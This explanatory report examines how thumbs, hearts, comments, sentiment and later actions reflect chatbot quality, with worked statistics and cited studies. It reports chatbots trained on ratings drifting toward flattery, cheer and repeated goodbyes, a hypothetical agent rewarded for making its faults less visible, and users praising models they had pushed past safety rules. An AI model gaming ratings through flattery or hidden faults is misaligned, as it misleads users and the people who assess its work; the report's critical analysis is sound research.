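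The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training by how well they match human preferences. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each and used the preference model to pick the best. The answers it picked were about as likely to take over the user's judgement as answers picked at random. The model therefore showed little of the apparent bias in the thumbs ratings, but it would not have corrected that bias either.

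### Better essays from a less popular assistant

People can also give low ratings to something that improves their work. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Microsoft Research experiment in which 297 people wrote two business briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, 153 of them used a version that made them plan before it wrote a draft. It showed questions about who the reader was and what the brief should achieve, then options for the structure and the issues to cover. The other 144 used an ordinary chat window beside a document. Everyone used the ordinary version for the second brief.

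| First brief | With planning | Without planning |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Workload (1–10) | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Quality of the brief (1–4) | 0.09 higher | – |
| Helpfulness of the AI (1–5) | 0.34 lower | – |

An LLM judge scored the briefs with no information about which version people had used. The gain in quality was modest, at about 0.29 standard deviations. Human raters who read 107 of the briefs agreed only moderately with the judge's scores, but they found a larger advantage of 0.44 points.

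People who used the planning version could feel the extra work, but they couldn't see that they would probably have written a slightly worse brief without that version, because nobody wrote the first brief both ways. Their ratings put the two versions in the wrong order for how well the assistant helped people write. The ratings may still have been right about whether the assistant was worth their time, since 11 extra minutes is a lot for a small improvement.

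People rated the assistant's helpfulness immediately after the first brief, before they could have known about two later benefits. On the second brief, people who had used the planning version still scored 0.07 points higher than the others, and they no longer took more time. Three days later, 65% of them could recall the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others, though the size of this difference is uncertain because only 159 people answered the follow-up.

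*Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) also found that ratings were more closely related to people's experience of using an AI system than to its effects. The system gave people prompts to help them write about gratitude, and 110 of them rated at least one prompt. Those who liked a larger share of the prompts reported a better experience (a correlation of 0.33), but the study found no significant link between likes and changes in well-being. It could easily have missed a weak link, because people liked about 87% of the prompts, which left little variation to analyse, and because a correlation below about 0.19 would not normally be statistically significant with 110 people.

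### What happened when Meta trained a chatbot to earn hearts

If a rating is only partly valid, training a model on it can make the problem worse. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which messages from Meta's chatbot would receive a heart, and used its predictions as one of three reward signals, alongside helpfulness and safety. They then compared a version that ignored hearts with two others, one that gave hearts a small weight and one that gave them a larger weight.

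| | Hearts ignored | Small weight | Larger weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Users often send a heart when a conversation ends pleasantly, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version trained with the larger weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

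The goodbyes were the most visible side effect, but they explain little of the rise in hearts. If a message with "bye" earns twice as many hearts as an average message, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% adds about 2% to the total. Most of the 28% increase probably came from a more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues describe as the clearest change. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where users may well want a warmer chatbot.

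The helpfulness score fell by 0.25, which implies that expert annotators would prefer the original chatbot's answer about 56% of the time. This is a small but real loss of helpfulness alongside a gain in hearts. Han and colleagues describe the fall as 16%, but that percentage means little because these are Bradley-Terry scores, like Chatbot Arena's, and only the differences between them matter.

Another Meta team later tried to learn from thumbs and other reactions to the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) explains why the team decided not to use models of these reactions directly as a training reward. Users often ignored a useful clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed. A model trained on their thumbs therefore favoured long answers over asking what the user meant.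 Thumbs-ups also tended to come at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, so the model learned to favour flattery.

The mix of positive and negative reactions also differed greatly between tasks, such as romantic role-play and making images, so a model could predict a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the task alone. Finally, the models relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. If someone has enjoyed ten replies and the eleventh is poor, a prediction based on the first ten will still be high. Nie and colleagues used predicted reactions only to help choose examples of good replies for training.

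### When ratings do carry information

Ratings can still be useful. OpenAI's observation that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong is compatible with everything above, because a negative rating can be good evidence of a fault even when a positive one is poor evidence of quality. Suppose that users rate 1,000 answers, 200 of which contain an error. They give a thumbs-down to 50 answers whose errors they notice and to 10 correct answers they dislike. They give the other 940 a thumbs-up, including the 150 with errors they missed.

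In that example, 50 of the 60 answers with a thumbs-down (83%) are wrong. But 150 of the 940 answers with a thumbs-up (16%) are also wrong, not much below the 20% error rate for all answers. It would therefore be unwise to assume that answers with a thumbs-up are correct.

Ratings are also related to whether people come back. Han and colleagues compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for how much they had used the chatbot. A share of hearts 10 percentage points higher went with 8% higher odds of returning. The same difference in thumbs-ups went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds. If 30% of users normally return, these differences correspond to return rates of about 31.6% for hearts, 31.0% for thumbs-ups and 28.5% for thumbs-downs.

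These associations are modest, and people who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to send hearts and to return. Return visits are also a questionable way to check ratings for sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found that people who had received sycophantic answers were more willing to use the same AI model again, so flattery could raise both ratings and return visits without improving the advice.

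The most impressive result in favour of ratings is that they can be used to predict how users will react to a new version of a chatbot before anyone has used it. Han and colleagues ran 10,000 fixed prompts through ten versions of Meta's chatbot and used their model to predict how many hearts each version would earn. The predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes Meta measured in live A/B tests. Such predictions can help a company avoid releasing a version that users will dislike.

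### Why predicting ratings does not make them valid

A model can predict ratings almost perfectly and still say nothing about whether answers are correct. Imagine that every answer has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, plus 20 percentage points if it is correct and 30 if it is warm. Version A of an assistant is correct 90% of the time and warm 20% of the time. Version B is correct 70% of the time and warm 80% of the time. Their shares of thumbs-ups are:

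A: 50 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 74%

B: 50 + 0.7 × 20 + 0.8 × 30 = 88%

A perfect prediction model would forecast 74% and 88%, and a live test would confirm both numbers. A company that used these numbers to decide would choose B, which makes three times as many mistakes. The forecast and the live test agree because both measure the same ratings, and neither includes separate evidence of correctness. Meta's model seems to have had this weakness, since Han and colleagues found it poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers and considered it useful mainly for improving tone.

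A model can also predict ratings without measuring the quality of the answers. Suppose that users give a thumbs-up to 90 of 100 rated role-play replies and 60 of 100 rated images. A model gives every role-play reply the same high score and every image the same low one. If you pick one item with a thumbs-up and one with a thumbs-down at random, the model scores them in the right order 48% of the time, in the wrong order 8% of the time, and equally the other 44%. Counting ties as half right, its accuracy is 70%, even though it gives good and bad role-play replies the same score.

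On the same measure, Han and colleagues' model scored 85% when predicting hearts for individual messages. Hearts were concentrated in a few kinds of conversation, so some of that accuracy may have come from recognising the subject. The 0.95 correlation avoids this problem because all ten versions answered the same prompts, but it could still reflect differences in tone.

A prediction model may become less accurate once a company trains a chatbot to score highly on it, because training favors answers that score highly, including those the model overrates. The ten chatbot versions behind the 0.95 correlation had not been trained to earn hearts, so the correlation may not hold for versions that have been.

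Nie and colleagues saw predictions fail in this way with the twelfth version of their chatbot, although their main reward model was trained on annotators' choices between answers, not on thumbs ratings. On prompts from real users, the model scored the new version higher than the old one 70.7% of the time, a win rate well above the 50–65% typical of successful versions. In the live test, however, active users engaged with the chatbot 2.9% less. The win rate on prompts from internal testing was only 43.7%, which could have warned the team. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a sign that training has gone too far.

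### What can a user judge, and when?

Many of these failures arise because companies ask for a rating before the user has the evidence to judge what the rating is meant to measure. Someone who has just read an answer knows whether it was polite, but may not find out for weeks whether the advice was sound.

| When the user can judge | Target qualities | Example |
|---|---|---|
| While reading | Tone, clarity, length, obvious irrelevance | A reply to a complaint sounds rude |
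| After trying the answer | Whether instructions or code work | The new password is accepted |
| Days or months later | Learning, quality of advice, lasting results | A student can solve the next problem alone |
| Possibly never | Facts the user can't check, important omissions | A summary of a contract leaves out a penalty clause |

The boundaries between the rows depend on the user. A lawyer might spot the missing clause immediately, and a programmer might see without running the code that it will fail. Asking for a rating later doesn't always help. In the Claude data, users who had adopted a false belief mostly kept it, so a later rating would probably have been just as favourable. To judge the qualities in the last row, a company needs an objective test or someone who knows more than the user.

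Timing matters even more for AI agents that work for hours. When an agent finishes rewriting a billing system, the user can judge whether the summary is clear, whether the agent interrupted too often and whether the program starts. They may not discover until the end of the month that the new system calculates refunds incorrectly. Claude Code asks users how a session is going, so their answers can reflect frustration with the work in progress but not faults that appear after the session ends.

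Suppose two versions of an agent each complete 100 jobs. Users approve of any job that appears successful, and a month later they know which jobs actually succeeded.

| Version | Sound work | Obvious failure | Hidden fault | Approval at the end of the job | Approval a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60 | 30 | 10 | 70% | 60% |
| New | 60 | 10 | 30 | 90% | 60% |

The new version is no better than the old one at doing the work correctly, but its failures are harder to see. Immediate approval therefore rises by 20 percentage points. Users are probably worse off, because a hidden fault can do damage for weeks before anyone fixes it. If the company trained the agent on the immediate ratings, it would reward the agent for making faults less visible.

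Users can also misjudge a job after seeing the result. Kewenig and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. They knew when they had started and finished, but not how long the same work would have taken without AI. A company that wants to know whether its agent saves time has to compare similar jobs done with and without it, because no user sees the same job done both ways.

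## What do comments and later behaviour add to a rating?

If a user presses thumbs-down and types "that menu was removed last year", the company learns what was wrong with the answer, which the click alone would not show. Follow-up messages and actions such as copying the text can also help explain a click, and they provide evidence about the many answers that nobody rates. But someone has to interpret this evidence, and the company needs to check how often the interpretations are right.

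### Turning comments into counts

An analyst can read fifty comments, but to compare thousands, a company has to sort them into categories, which researchers call coding. Wilhelmi and colleagues did this for ten chatbots that used clinical guidelines to answer German patients' questions about rheumatic diseases. Patients rated 2,671 of 6,291 answers. They liked 92.9% of the rated answers, disliked the other 190, and selected a main reason for each dislike.

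For 125 of the 190 dislikes, that reason was "insufficient". Wilhelmi and colleagues take this to mean that the answers lacked detail, but an answer can also be insufficient because it is unclear or leaves out a treatment. The comments were more specific. One patient called an answer accurate but wanted a paragraph comparing MRI and CT scans. Another pointed out that the drugs Rinvoq and Xeljanz are approved for a form of spinal arthritis. Because the guideline was out of date, at least one chatbot answer had said that no drug of that type was approved. A longer answer might have satisfied the first patient, but addressing the second complaint required a newer source.

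The researchers coded the comments in four steps:

1. They drew 100 comments at random and had a language model suggest categories in five batches of 20. The last batches produced no new categories, which suggested that the sample was large enough.
2. A rheumatologist merged overlapping categories, refined the definitions and coded the examples by hand. A comment could belong to several categories.
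3. They put examples coded by the doctor into the model's prompt, and the model coded all the comments. It did this three times, in case the order of the categories affected the results.
4. They compared the model's codes with human codes for 50 random comments. The two agreed 88.8% of the time.

The largest category, with 42.7% of comments, was "response quality and clinical accuracy". It included the request for a paragraph on scans, although that patient had called the answer accurate. A company could not calculate an error rate from this count. It would need to count reports of false statements, reports of omissions, and praise separately.

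### Why 88.8% agreement needs a second number

Two coders can agree most of the time just because a category is rare. Suppose 10 of 100 comments are about sources, and a model never uses that category. It still agrees with a perfect human coder on 90% of the comments, but it finds none of the 10 about sources.

Wilhelmi and colleagues' five most common categories each covered between 9% and 43% of comments. If they averaged agreement over categories, a model that assigned none of the five would have scored about 82%, so the reported 88.8% is less impressive than it sounds.

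Chance-corrected measures compare the observed agreement, *A*, with the agreement expected by chance, *C*:

(*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The most common version, Cohen's kappa, calculates *C* from how often each coder uses the category. If the human uses it for a share *h* of comments and the model for a share *m*, then:

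*C* = *hm* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *m*)

In the example, *h* is 10% and *m* is 0%, so *C* is 90% and kappa is 0, which correctly shows that the model is useless for finding comments about sources.

Kappa is unstable when a category is very rare. Suppose that two coders each put 2 of 100 comments in a category. If they choose the same two, kappa is 1. If they share only one, it is 0.49, and if they share none, it is slightly below zero. Agreement ranges only from 96% to 100%. Wilhelmi and colleagues therefore used Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement from the average of the two coders' shares, π:

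*C* = 2π(1 − π)

The paper reports an AC1 of 0.85 for comments on answers and describes this as substantial agreement. But AC1 can be too forgiving. The model that never found a comment about sources still gets a high score. Its observed agreement is 0.90, π is 5% and *C*, the agreement expected by chance, is 9.5%, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / 0.905 = 0.89.

A company should therefore also report recall and precision for each category. Recall is the share of the comments the human coder put in the category that the model also put there. Precision is the share of the comments the model put in the category that the human coder also put there. The useless model has a recall of zero. In a check of 50 comments, a category that covers 10% of them has only five examples, so the company may need to add more comments from rare categories.

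### A model that codes well may judge badly

Wilhelmi and colleagues also had the language model rate all 6,291 answers, and compared its ratings of 100 answers with those of two rheumatologists. On correctness, the model agreed with the doctors fairly well (0.82 and 0.74 on AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered scales). But it gave only 21.9% of all answers the top rating for being ready to show to patients, while the doctors gave that rating to 93% and 86% of the answers they checked. A company therefore needs to check a model's ratings on each question separately, because the same model can be reliable on one question and far too strict on another.

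According to the model, 79.1% of the answers were fully correct, which leaves about 1,315 that were not. Even if all 190 dislikes were for these answers, patients would have disliked only 14% of them. Patients did not rate most answers, and many of the faults were minor or concerned outdated information that a patient could hardly have recognised.

The model also rated 6% of answers, about 377, as having major errors that could cause harm. That may be too high, because when the model separately flagged 11 answers as potentially unsafe, the two doctors each agreed about only one, and it was the same answer.

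### Frustration and thanks in developers' messages

Most users never write a comment, but many say something in the chat. *Reading Between the Lines* tested whether the tone of those messages could supplement thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on Google's assistant for programmers. The sample was 372 people who had used the assistant more than ten times over nine weeks in 2025, and their conversations contained about 36,000 turns.

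Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, classified the sentiment of each message on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. The researchers treated the result as a judgement of the assistant's previous reply, so they left out the first message in each conversation. The model often misclassified pasted error messages as complaints. Whenever it classified a message as negative, the researchers used a second prompt to separate the programmer's own words from the error text, and the model reclassified only those words.

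About 7% of turns were classified as negative and 1% as positive, roughly 2,900 turns in total, compared with about 200 that had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then checked the classifications in two ways.

Only 32 turns had both a thumbs up or down from the user and positive or negative sentiment detected by the model. The two measures were significantly related (χ² = 7.98), which implies a correlation of √(7.98/32) ≈ 0.5, but with so few turns the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7.

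Two of the researchers also labelled 50 random messages from each category by hand, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.72. The model's label matched their final decision for 85% of negative messages, 75% of neutral ones and 69% of positive ones. A team looking for bad answers could therefore read the negative messages and waste little time.

The neutral messages are a bigger problem. If these percentages apply to messages grouped by the model's label, human labellers saw satisfaction or dissatisfaction in a quarter of the messages the model labelled neutral. Those messages made up 75% of all turns, so the model missed a signal in about 19% of turns and correctly found one in less than 7%. This is partly because the labellers could count moving smoothly to the next step as satisfaction, even if the programmer used no emotional words.

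The method also can't cover people who leave after one message, as they did in about a third of conversations. Programmers have to complain to get a better reply but gain nothing by praising a good one, so the seven-to-one ratio of negative to positive messages doesn't mean that most replies were bad. Sentiment was only weakly related to whether people kept using the assistant (a correlation of 0.15).

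### Satisfaction scores that come with reasons

A sentiment label gives little idea of why a user was unhappy. Microsoft's *Learning from interaction with Microsoft Copilot (web)* describes SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics), a method Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024. According to *RUBICON Rubric Based Evaluation of Domain Specific Human AI Conversations* (2024), a language model looks for signs of satisfaction in conversations with a thumbs-up and signs of dissatisfaction in those with a thumbs-down. It turns these signs into a list of criteria, which a model can use to score conversations that nobody rated.

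For example, a list of criteria might add points when a user thanks the assistant and subtract points when a user repeats a question. An analyst can then see which criteria produced a low score. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025), a study that used SPUR, subtracts the dissatisfaction score from the satisfaction score to get a total between −100 and 100. Keeping both scores is useful because a total of zero could come from a user who showed no reaction or from one who was delighted by one answer and furious about the next.

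SPUR learns from thumbs ratings, so it can also learn their biases. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, its criteria may count signs that a user enjoyed being flattered as signs of satisfaction. If people with serious complaints don't leave a rating, SPUR has few examples of how those people write.

*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods against the one-to-five scores that 90 Chinese users gave to 6,474 individual answers. The users were planning recipes, gifts, travel or how to learn a skill. The last column of the table gives each method's F1 score for finding answers scored three or less. F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.

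| Method | Correlation with users' scores | Finding dissatisfied users (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Method modelled on SPUR | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| LLM judge without examples | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| The same user's score for a similar past answer | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| LLM judge with a summary of the user's past ratings | 0.36 | 0.37 |

In the last method, a model compared answers a user had scored three with answers the same user had scored four, and then fours with fives, to work out what that person considered acceptable. This helped, but reusing one of the person's old scores achieved almost the same correlation, so much of the improvement probably came from knowing how generously each person rates.

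The test put SPUR at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues converted its "satisfied" and "dissatisfied" labels into scores of 4 and 3, which limits the correlation. They also defined the task as judging an answer from the conversation up to that point, which excluded the user's next message and any thanks or complaint it might have contained.

Even people find it difficult to judge someone else's satisfaction from a transcript. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used a classifier to estimate the quality of interactions. Thoughtful Technologist's commentary on the paper, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, reports that human annotators judging quality in 149 validation conversations had a kappa of only 0.13. Google's study may have found a higher kappa, 0.72, partly because its sample contained far more openly positive and negative messages than ordinary conversations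 do.

The classifier may still be useful for comparing large groups. In a passage quoted by National Review, Chatterji and colleagues report that ratings from both the classifier and direct user feedback were higher for requests for information or advice than for other messages. Errors in individual conversations can average out in such a comparison, unless the classifier makes different errors for different kinds of request.

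High accuracy can be misleading here, just as high agreement is for rare comments. *CAUSE*, a study of systems that help users complete tasks such as bookings, notes that most users in the standard test sets are satisfied, so a program can achieve high accuracy without identifying any unhappy users.

### Can a model learn from users' corrections?

Follow-up messages often say how to improve an answer, so they look like ideal training data. Researchers disagree about whether they are.

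Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of conversations. LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, where people mostly test models, and WildChat comes from a free chatbot that people used for everyday tasks. They counted praise as positive feedback, while negative feedback included rephrasing a request, pointing out an error with or without a correction, and asking for missing information. By this definition, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

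Praise was not always a sign of a good answer. In LMSYS, much of the praise came from users who had got a model to break its safety rules. Training a model to produce more of the answers people praised could make it less safe.

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on negative feedback. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the conversations, write two sets of new answers to the original requests. They gave it the user's complaint for one set but not the other. They then trained two smaller models on the new answers and tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and on 500 longer and harder questions from WildBench.

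Training on answers that used the complaints gave better results than training on new answers to randomly chosen requests in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, but worse results in all four on WildBench. For example, one model trained on WildChat scored 6.86 on MT-Bench with answers that used the complaints and 6.19 with the new answers, but 23.4 and 28.7 respectively on WildBench.

These results show that this way of using feedback is unreliable, but not that the users' messages contained little information, because the software that detected feedback made many mistakes. In conversations that the researchers had labelled in full, it found only 36% of the feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. When it also had to separate positive from negative feedback, only 30% of the messages it classified as negative feedback were correctly classified. Many of the messages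 treated as complaints in the training data may therefore have been ordinary requests.

A correction that suits one user can also be wrong for others. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A vegan recipe is a better answer for that person, but a model trained on it might give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort real feedback, it classified only 47.9% as feedback that would improve the answer for other people asking the same question.

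### What happens when the error is known

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback is more useful than Liu and colleagues' results suggest, and that LLM judges fail to detect the improvement it brings. To test this, they planted errors in 2,000 answers to difficult questions, for example by reversing a condition in code. They then had two models improve the answers, with or without a simulated user's message. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, in the share of errors the models fixed when they had the message.

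| What the simulated user wrote | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | +3.4 | +10.3 |
| What the problem is | +6.3 | +16.7 |
| How to fix it | +9.3 | +31.6 |

The first row resembles a bare thumbs-down, and the last row resembles a detailed comment. The detailed message helped about three times as much as the bare one, which is a good reason to give users a place to explain their ratings. The larger model gained less because it already fixed 86% of the errors without help.

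In some cases, only the version written with feedback had fixed the planted error. An LLM judge should have preferred that version every time, but it did so in 81% of these cases for the smaller model and only 55% for the larger one. Improvements in style seemed to sway the judge, and it was worse at recognising a correction when a capable model could not fix the error alone.

According to the paper's summary, feedback raised the share of resolved issues in real conversations by 16 to 27 percentage points. In the body of the paper, the larger model's share rose from 70% to 89%, a gain of 19 points, and the smaller model's from 26% to 53%, a gain of 27. Rounding can't account for the difference between 16 and 19.

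A more serious problem is that an automatic judge decided whether an issue was resolved by reading the user's feedback and checking whether the new answer addressed it. This favours the version written with access to that feedback, and an answer can address a complaint without becoming correct. The judge agreed well with human annotators on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81), but on 63 real cases kappa was only 0.24. If the judge and the annotators had each called 70% of the answers resolved, that would mean they agreed in 68% of cases, when chance alone would produce 58%.

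The same weakness affects the finding that LLM judges often reject corrected answers to real users. The table covers the real cases where only the version written with feedback resolved the issue, according to the automatic check.

| Model that revised the answers | Cases | Judge preferred the version with feedback | Judge preferred the version without | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
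| Smaller | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

These figures match the 34% and 54% in the paper's summary. When the two automatic judges disagreed, either could have been wrong. The judge that compared the answers was not shown the user's complaint, and the judge that checked whether the issue was resolved often disagreed with people.

The planted errors provide good evidence that a specific correction helps a model repair the answer in question, and that LLM judges can miss the repair. The evidence from real conversations is similar, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models, so their results don't contradict Liu and colleagues' mixed results from training on feedback. But they are a reason to distrust the scores in Liu and colleagues' experiment, because a language model graded both of its tests.

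A company can use corrections without settling the dispute. It can fix the current answer with a correction, and have someone check that the correction is true and would help other users before adding it to the training data.

### Copying, regenerating and leaving

Users who neither rate an answer nor comment on it still do something next. These actions are common and require no extra effort from users, but each can follow a good answer or a bad one.

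| Action | After a good answer | After a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the question | The answer helped the user see what to ask | The assistant misunderstood |
| Copying the text | The user is putting it to use | The user is pasting it elsewhere to check or correct it |
| Regenerating the answer | The user wants a second idea for a slogan | The first version was wrong |
| Leaving | The problem is solved | The user has given up |

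How much an action reveals depends on how much more often it follows good answers than bad ones:

odds of a good answer after the action = odds before × P(action | good) / P(action | bad)

Suppose that 80% of answers are good, so the odds that an answer is good are 4 to 1. If users leave after 60% of good answers and 50% of bad ones, a departure raises the odds only to 4 × 0.6/0.5 = 4.8, or an 83% chance. A company that counted every departure as a success would therefore learn almost nothing. If users repeat the same question after 3% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, a repeat lowers the odds to 4 × 0.03/0.3 = 0.4, or a 29% chance. In this example, repeats are much rarer than departures but are far better evidence of whether an answer was good.

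These probabilities vary with the task. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) found that in troubleshooting, satisfaction was lower when conversations were longer and more repetitive. Similarly, conversations by Google's programmers averaged about ten turns when their tone was negative, six when positive and four when neutral. But *BoRP* (2026), a paper on measuring satisfaction with chatbots, warns that a long session can mean the user is absorbed or confused. Someone practising Spanish, for example, may talk for an hour because the lesson is going well.

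The order of events can also reverse their meaning. A programmer who copies code and leaves looks satisfied, but if they return ten minutes later with an error message, the copying was the start of a failed attempt. A company that stores only a daily count of copies can't distinguish this from success, so it needs to record when each action happened and which answer it followed.

A user's later actions are most useful for interpreting a rating when the two seem to conflict. If a user gives an answer a thumbs-up and then asks the same question again, they may have rated its tone before discovering that the instructions didn't work. If a user gives a thumbs-down but copies the whole answer, it may have been correct but unwelcome. Reviewers can read a random sample of each combination to estimate how often these explanations are right, and the company can then correct its rating totals.

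## What can statistics recover from ambiguous ratings?

Suppose an analyst inherits a year of user ratings for the AI assistant on a software company's help site. The log contains thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, star ratings from an older widget, and replies from randomly chosen users who were asked whether their answer was wrong. It's too late to reword the buttons, but the analyst can still learn a lot by splitting the totals and checking a small number of answers by hand. All figures for this company are invented.

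### Splitting the totals

The share of thumbs-ups fell from 82% in March to 74% in April. Before looking for a fault in the assistant, the analyst should check whether people rated the same kinds of answer in both months.

| Task | Ratings, March | Thumbs-up, March | Ratings, April | Thumbs-up, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password resets | 800 | 90% | 400 | 95% |
| Installation problems | 200 | 50% | 600 | 60% |
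| All | 1,000 | 82% | 1,000 | 74% |

Ratings improved for both tasks, but the overall result fell because installation problems, which got lower ratings in both months, grew from a fifth of the ratings to three-fifths. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. For a fair comparison, the analyst can apply April's results to March's mix of tasks, which gives 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%, or 6 percentage points higher than in March.

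A better assistant can itself cause this kind of shift. In *When Both Sides Adapt*, Li (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which two models each draft a routine email for 100 users. Both produce a usable draft 90% of the time, but one model's drafts are more often excellent, and users who get an excellent draft then ask for something harder. The better model succeeds on 70% of these harder requests, and the other model on 30%. But in the second round, the better model's overall success rate is 72%, compared with 83% for the other, because most of its requests are harder ones. Randomly assigning users to models doesn't prevent this, because it makes the users comparable but not the tasks they bring after the first answer. Li recommends reporting the mix of requests and the results for each task alongside the total.

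The analyst should also separate the ratings by widget version, because a new label or layout can change who clicks and what they mean by it. If the company changed the widget on 10 April, the ratings from before and after that date should go in separate columns.

Splitting by user shows whether a few people supply most of the ratings. One person's ratings tend to resemble each other, so 500 ratings from 50 people contain less information than 500 from 500 people. If each person leaves *m* ratings, and two ratings by the same person have a correlation of *c*, then *n* ratings are worth about this many independent ones:

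*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*c*)

With ten ratings per person and a correlation of 0.3 between ratings from the same person, 500 ratings carry as much information as about 135 independent ones (500/3.7). An analyst who treats all 500 as independent will calculate confidence intervals about half as wide as they should be.

But the more groups the analyst creates, the fewer ratings each contains, and the more differences will appear by chance. Among 20 groups in which nothing has changed, one will typically show a "significant" change at the 5% level. Choosing the groups before looking at the results is safer.

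### Checking what the thumbs-downs mean

The company has another AI assistant inside its app, and thumbs-downs on its answers rose from 400 in March to 500 in April. To find out whether factual errors rose too, the company needs an audit sample, a random sample of answers that trained reviewers judge against written criteria. Reviewers read 100 of the thumbs-down answers from each month.

| | March | April |
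|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-downs | 400 | 500 |
| Factual errors among the 100 reviewed | 30 | 20 |
| Estimated errors among all thumbs-downs | 120 | 100 |
| 95% interval | 89–151 | 65–135 |

If there are *T* thumbs-downs and reviewers find errors in a share *p* of the *n* they read, the estimate is *Tp* and the margin of error is:

1.96 × *T* × √[(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) × (1 − *n*/*T*)]

The last factor reduces the margin because reviewers have read a large share of the thumbs-downs. The factor would be zero if they had read them all.

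Complaints rose by a quarter while the estimated number of errors fell by a sixth, so the extra complaints were probably about something else. But the analyst can't claim that errors fell, because the interval for the change runs from 67 fewer errors to 27 more. The intervals for the two estimates also overlap, but that is a rougher test, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant. If the error shares stayed at 30% and 20%, reviewers would have to read about 280 thumbs-downs a month before a fall of 20 errors was two standard errors from zero.

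The reviewers also need to apply the same standard in both months. If they become more lenient over time, errors will appear to fall. Mixing the two months' conversations and hiding the dates prevents this.

An audit of thumbs-downs can't show how many errors users missed or didn't report. Suppose the app's assistant gave 50,000 answers in April, and reviewers read a random 100 of the 49,500 that did not receive a thumbs-down. If they find 6 errors, the estimate for all 49,500 is about 3,000 errors, with an interval from roughly 1,400 to 6,200. Even the low end of that interval is ten times the number of errors among the thumbs-downs.

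### Correcting for users' mistakes

On the help site, the company randomly chose which users to ask, so their replies avoid one problem with the thumbs. Users who ignored the question could still differ from those who replied, though weighting or a follow-up can address that. But users who reply can be wrong, so the share who say their answer was bad can differ from the share of answers that were bad.

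Doctors have the same difficulty when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. A test's sensitivity is the share of sick people it identifies, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. For the help site, sensitivity is the share of bad answers that users report as bad, and specificity is the share of good answers that they don't. Reports come from both kinds of answer:

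observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose 12% of users say their answer was bad, sensitivity is 60% and specificity is 95%. The true rate of bad answers is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07/0.55 = 12.7%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 127 are bad, and users report 76 of them. They also report 44 of the 873 good ones, which makes 120 reports.

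The observed rate is close to the true one only because the 51 bad answers that users missed nearly balance the 44 good ones they reported. If 20% of users had complained, the true rate would have been 27.3%, and if 8% had, it would have been 5.5%. The direction of the bias depends on the true rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows for LLM judges. With these error rates, the raw figure is too high when fewer than 11% of answers are bad and too low when more are.

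*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula in a comparison of scientific reviews. GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of review comments by whether the two comments made a similar point. On 164 pairs with trusted labels, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (87.1%) and 91 of the 94 others (96.8%). The study used those two rates to correct the totals, which assumes that GPT-5.4 was equally accurate on the other pairs.

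### When is a rating too ambiguous to analyse?

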